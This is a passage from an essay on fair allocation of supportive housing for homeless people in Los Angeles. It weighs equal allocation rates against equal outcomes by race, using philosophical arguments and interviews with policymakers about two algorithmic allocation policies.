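A person can also have a claim to equal treatment that does not depend on outcomes. Sen gives the example of a woman who earns less than the men in the same job. She can object because she does the same work, whether or not her life is worse than theirs. Similarly, an agency that refuses an applicant a flat because of race wrongs that person, even if they soon find another home. Such claims are a strong argument for conditional allocation parity because they concern people who are alike in the relevant ways. They give no reason to serve groups at the same overall rate if their members have different needs.

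### The practical case for equal rates

Much of the case for allocation parity is practical, because an agency can verify who received a home. Sen points out that equal results are in principle observable too, whereas checking that total benefit has been maximised requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. But observing results takes longer and can be intrusive. Cohen imagines an official from the "Ministry of Equality" calling to ask whether somebody is unusually happy. Returns to homelessness are less private than happiness, but an agency still has to track people long after they leave its care.

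It is also harder to fake a move into housing than to exaggerate a need for it. Los Angeles policymakers told Johnston and colleagues that scores on the vulnerability survey are sometimes inflated, because clients learn that high scores lead to housing and case managers want their clients housed. A policy that relies on these scores will favour whoever exaggerates most. Counting how many people of each race moved into housing avoids this problem.

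However, an agency can easily satisfy the count in other ways, such as by housing the easiest clients in each group or giving one group the worst flats. One policymaker said that older supportive housing tends to be in poorer areas with fewer services. The count also leaves out people the system never reaches. Another policymaker said that Hispanic people receive street outreach at lower rates than they experience homelessness. An agency could therefore house the same share of each group in its records and still house a smaller share of all homeless Hispanic people than of other groups.

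The remaining practical argument is that an agency should answer only for what it controls. A housing agency does not set rents or wages and cannot undo a lifetime of discrimination, so blaming it for the whole gap in homelessness seems unfair. But the agency does not fully control allocation either. Undocumented people cannot get supportive housing in Los Angeles, and some parts of the county build none. One policymaker described having to house particular clients, regardless of their scores, because a politician had called.

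The agency has some control over outcomes, since it can influence which buildings it uses and how long support lasts. One reasonable division of responsibility would hold the agency accountable for the share of each group it serves and how much its help achieves, and governments accountable for differences in baseline risk.

### The choice put to Los Angeles policymakers

Johnston and colleagues interviewed each of their 13 policymakers for 60 to 75 minutes. They showed the policymakers charts, broken down by race, of who received supportive housing and who left homelessness under past practice and under two algorithmic policies, one for allocation parity and one for outcome parity. The two algorithmic policies had the same estimated effect on total exits from homelessness, so choosing one over the other did not mean helping fewer people.

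The policymakers reached no consensus. The researchers did not count how many preferred each policy, and they had recruited everyone through a contact at the homelessness authority. Only two of the 13 had been homeless. The interviews are therefore more useful for understanding people's reasons than for measuring opinion.

The policymaker who felt better about allocation parity feared that Latino and Asian people might "get the short end of the stick" under a model trained on the city's records if the city had mostly helped white and Black people in the past. In Tang and colleagues' test, the outcome-parity policy cut housing for the racial category that includes Asian people, which lends this worry some support. But the allocation-parity policy relies on the same records to decide who would benefit, so bad data could still lead it to choose the wrong people within a group, even though it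 protects each group's share of the housing.

The objection to allocation parity, that not everybody needs permanent supportive housing, fits what other policymakers said about their clients. Some clients need the structure of interim housing before they can manage a flat, and a 19-year-old should not have to stay in the same place for life. A shared shelter can bring back the experience of jail for someone who spent a long time there. If such circumstances are more common in one group, equal rates would give some of its members the wrong kind of help. An agency could meet this objection without adopting outcome parity, by giving people with similar needs the same chance of the help that suits them.
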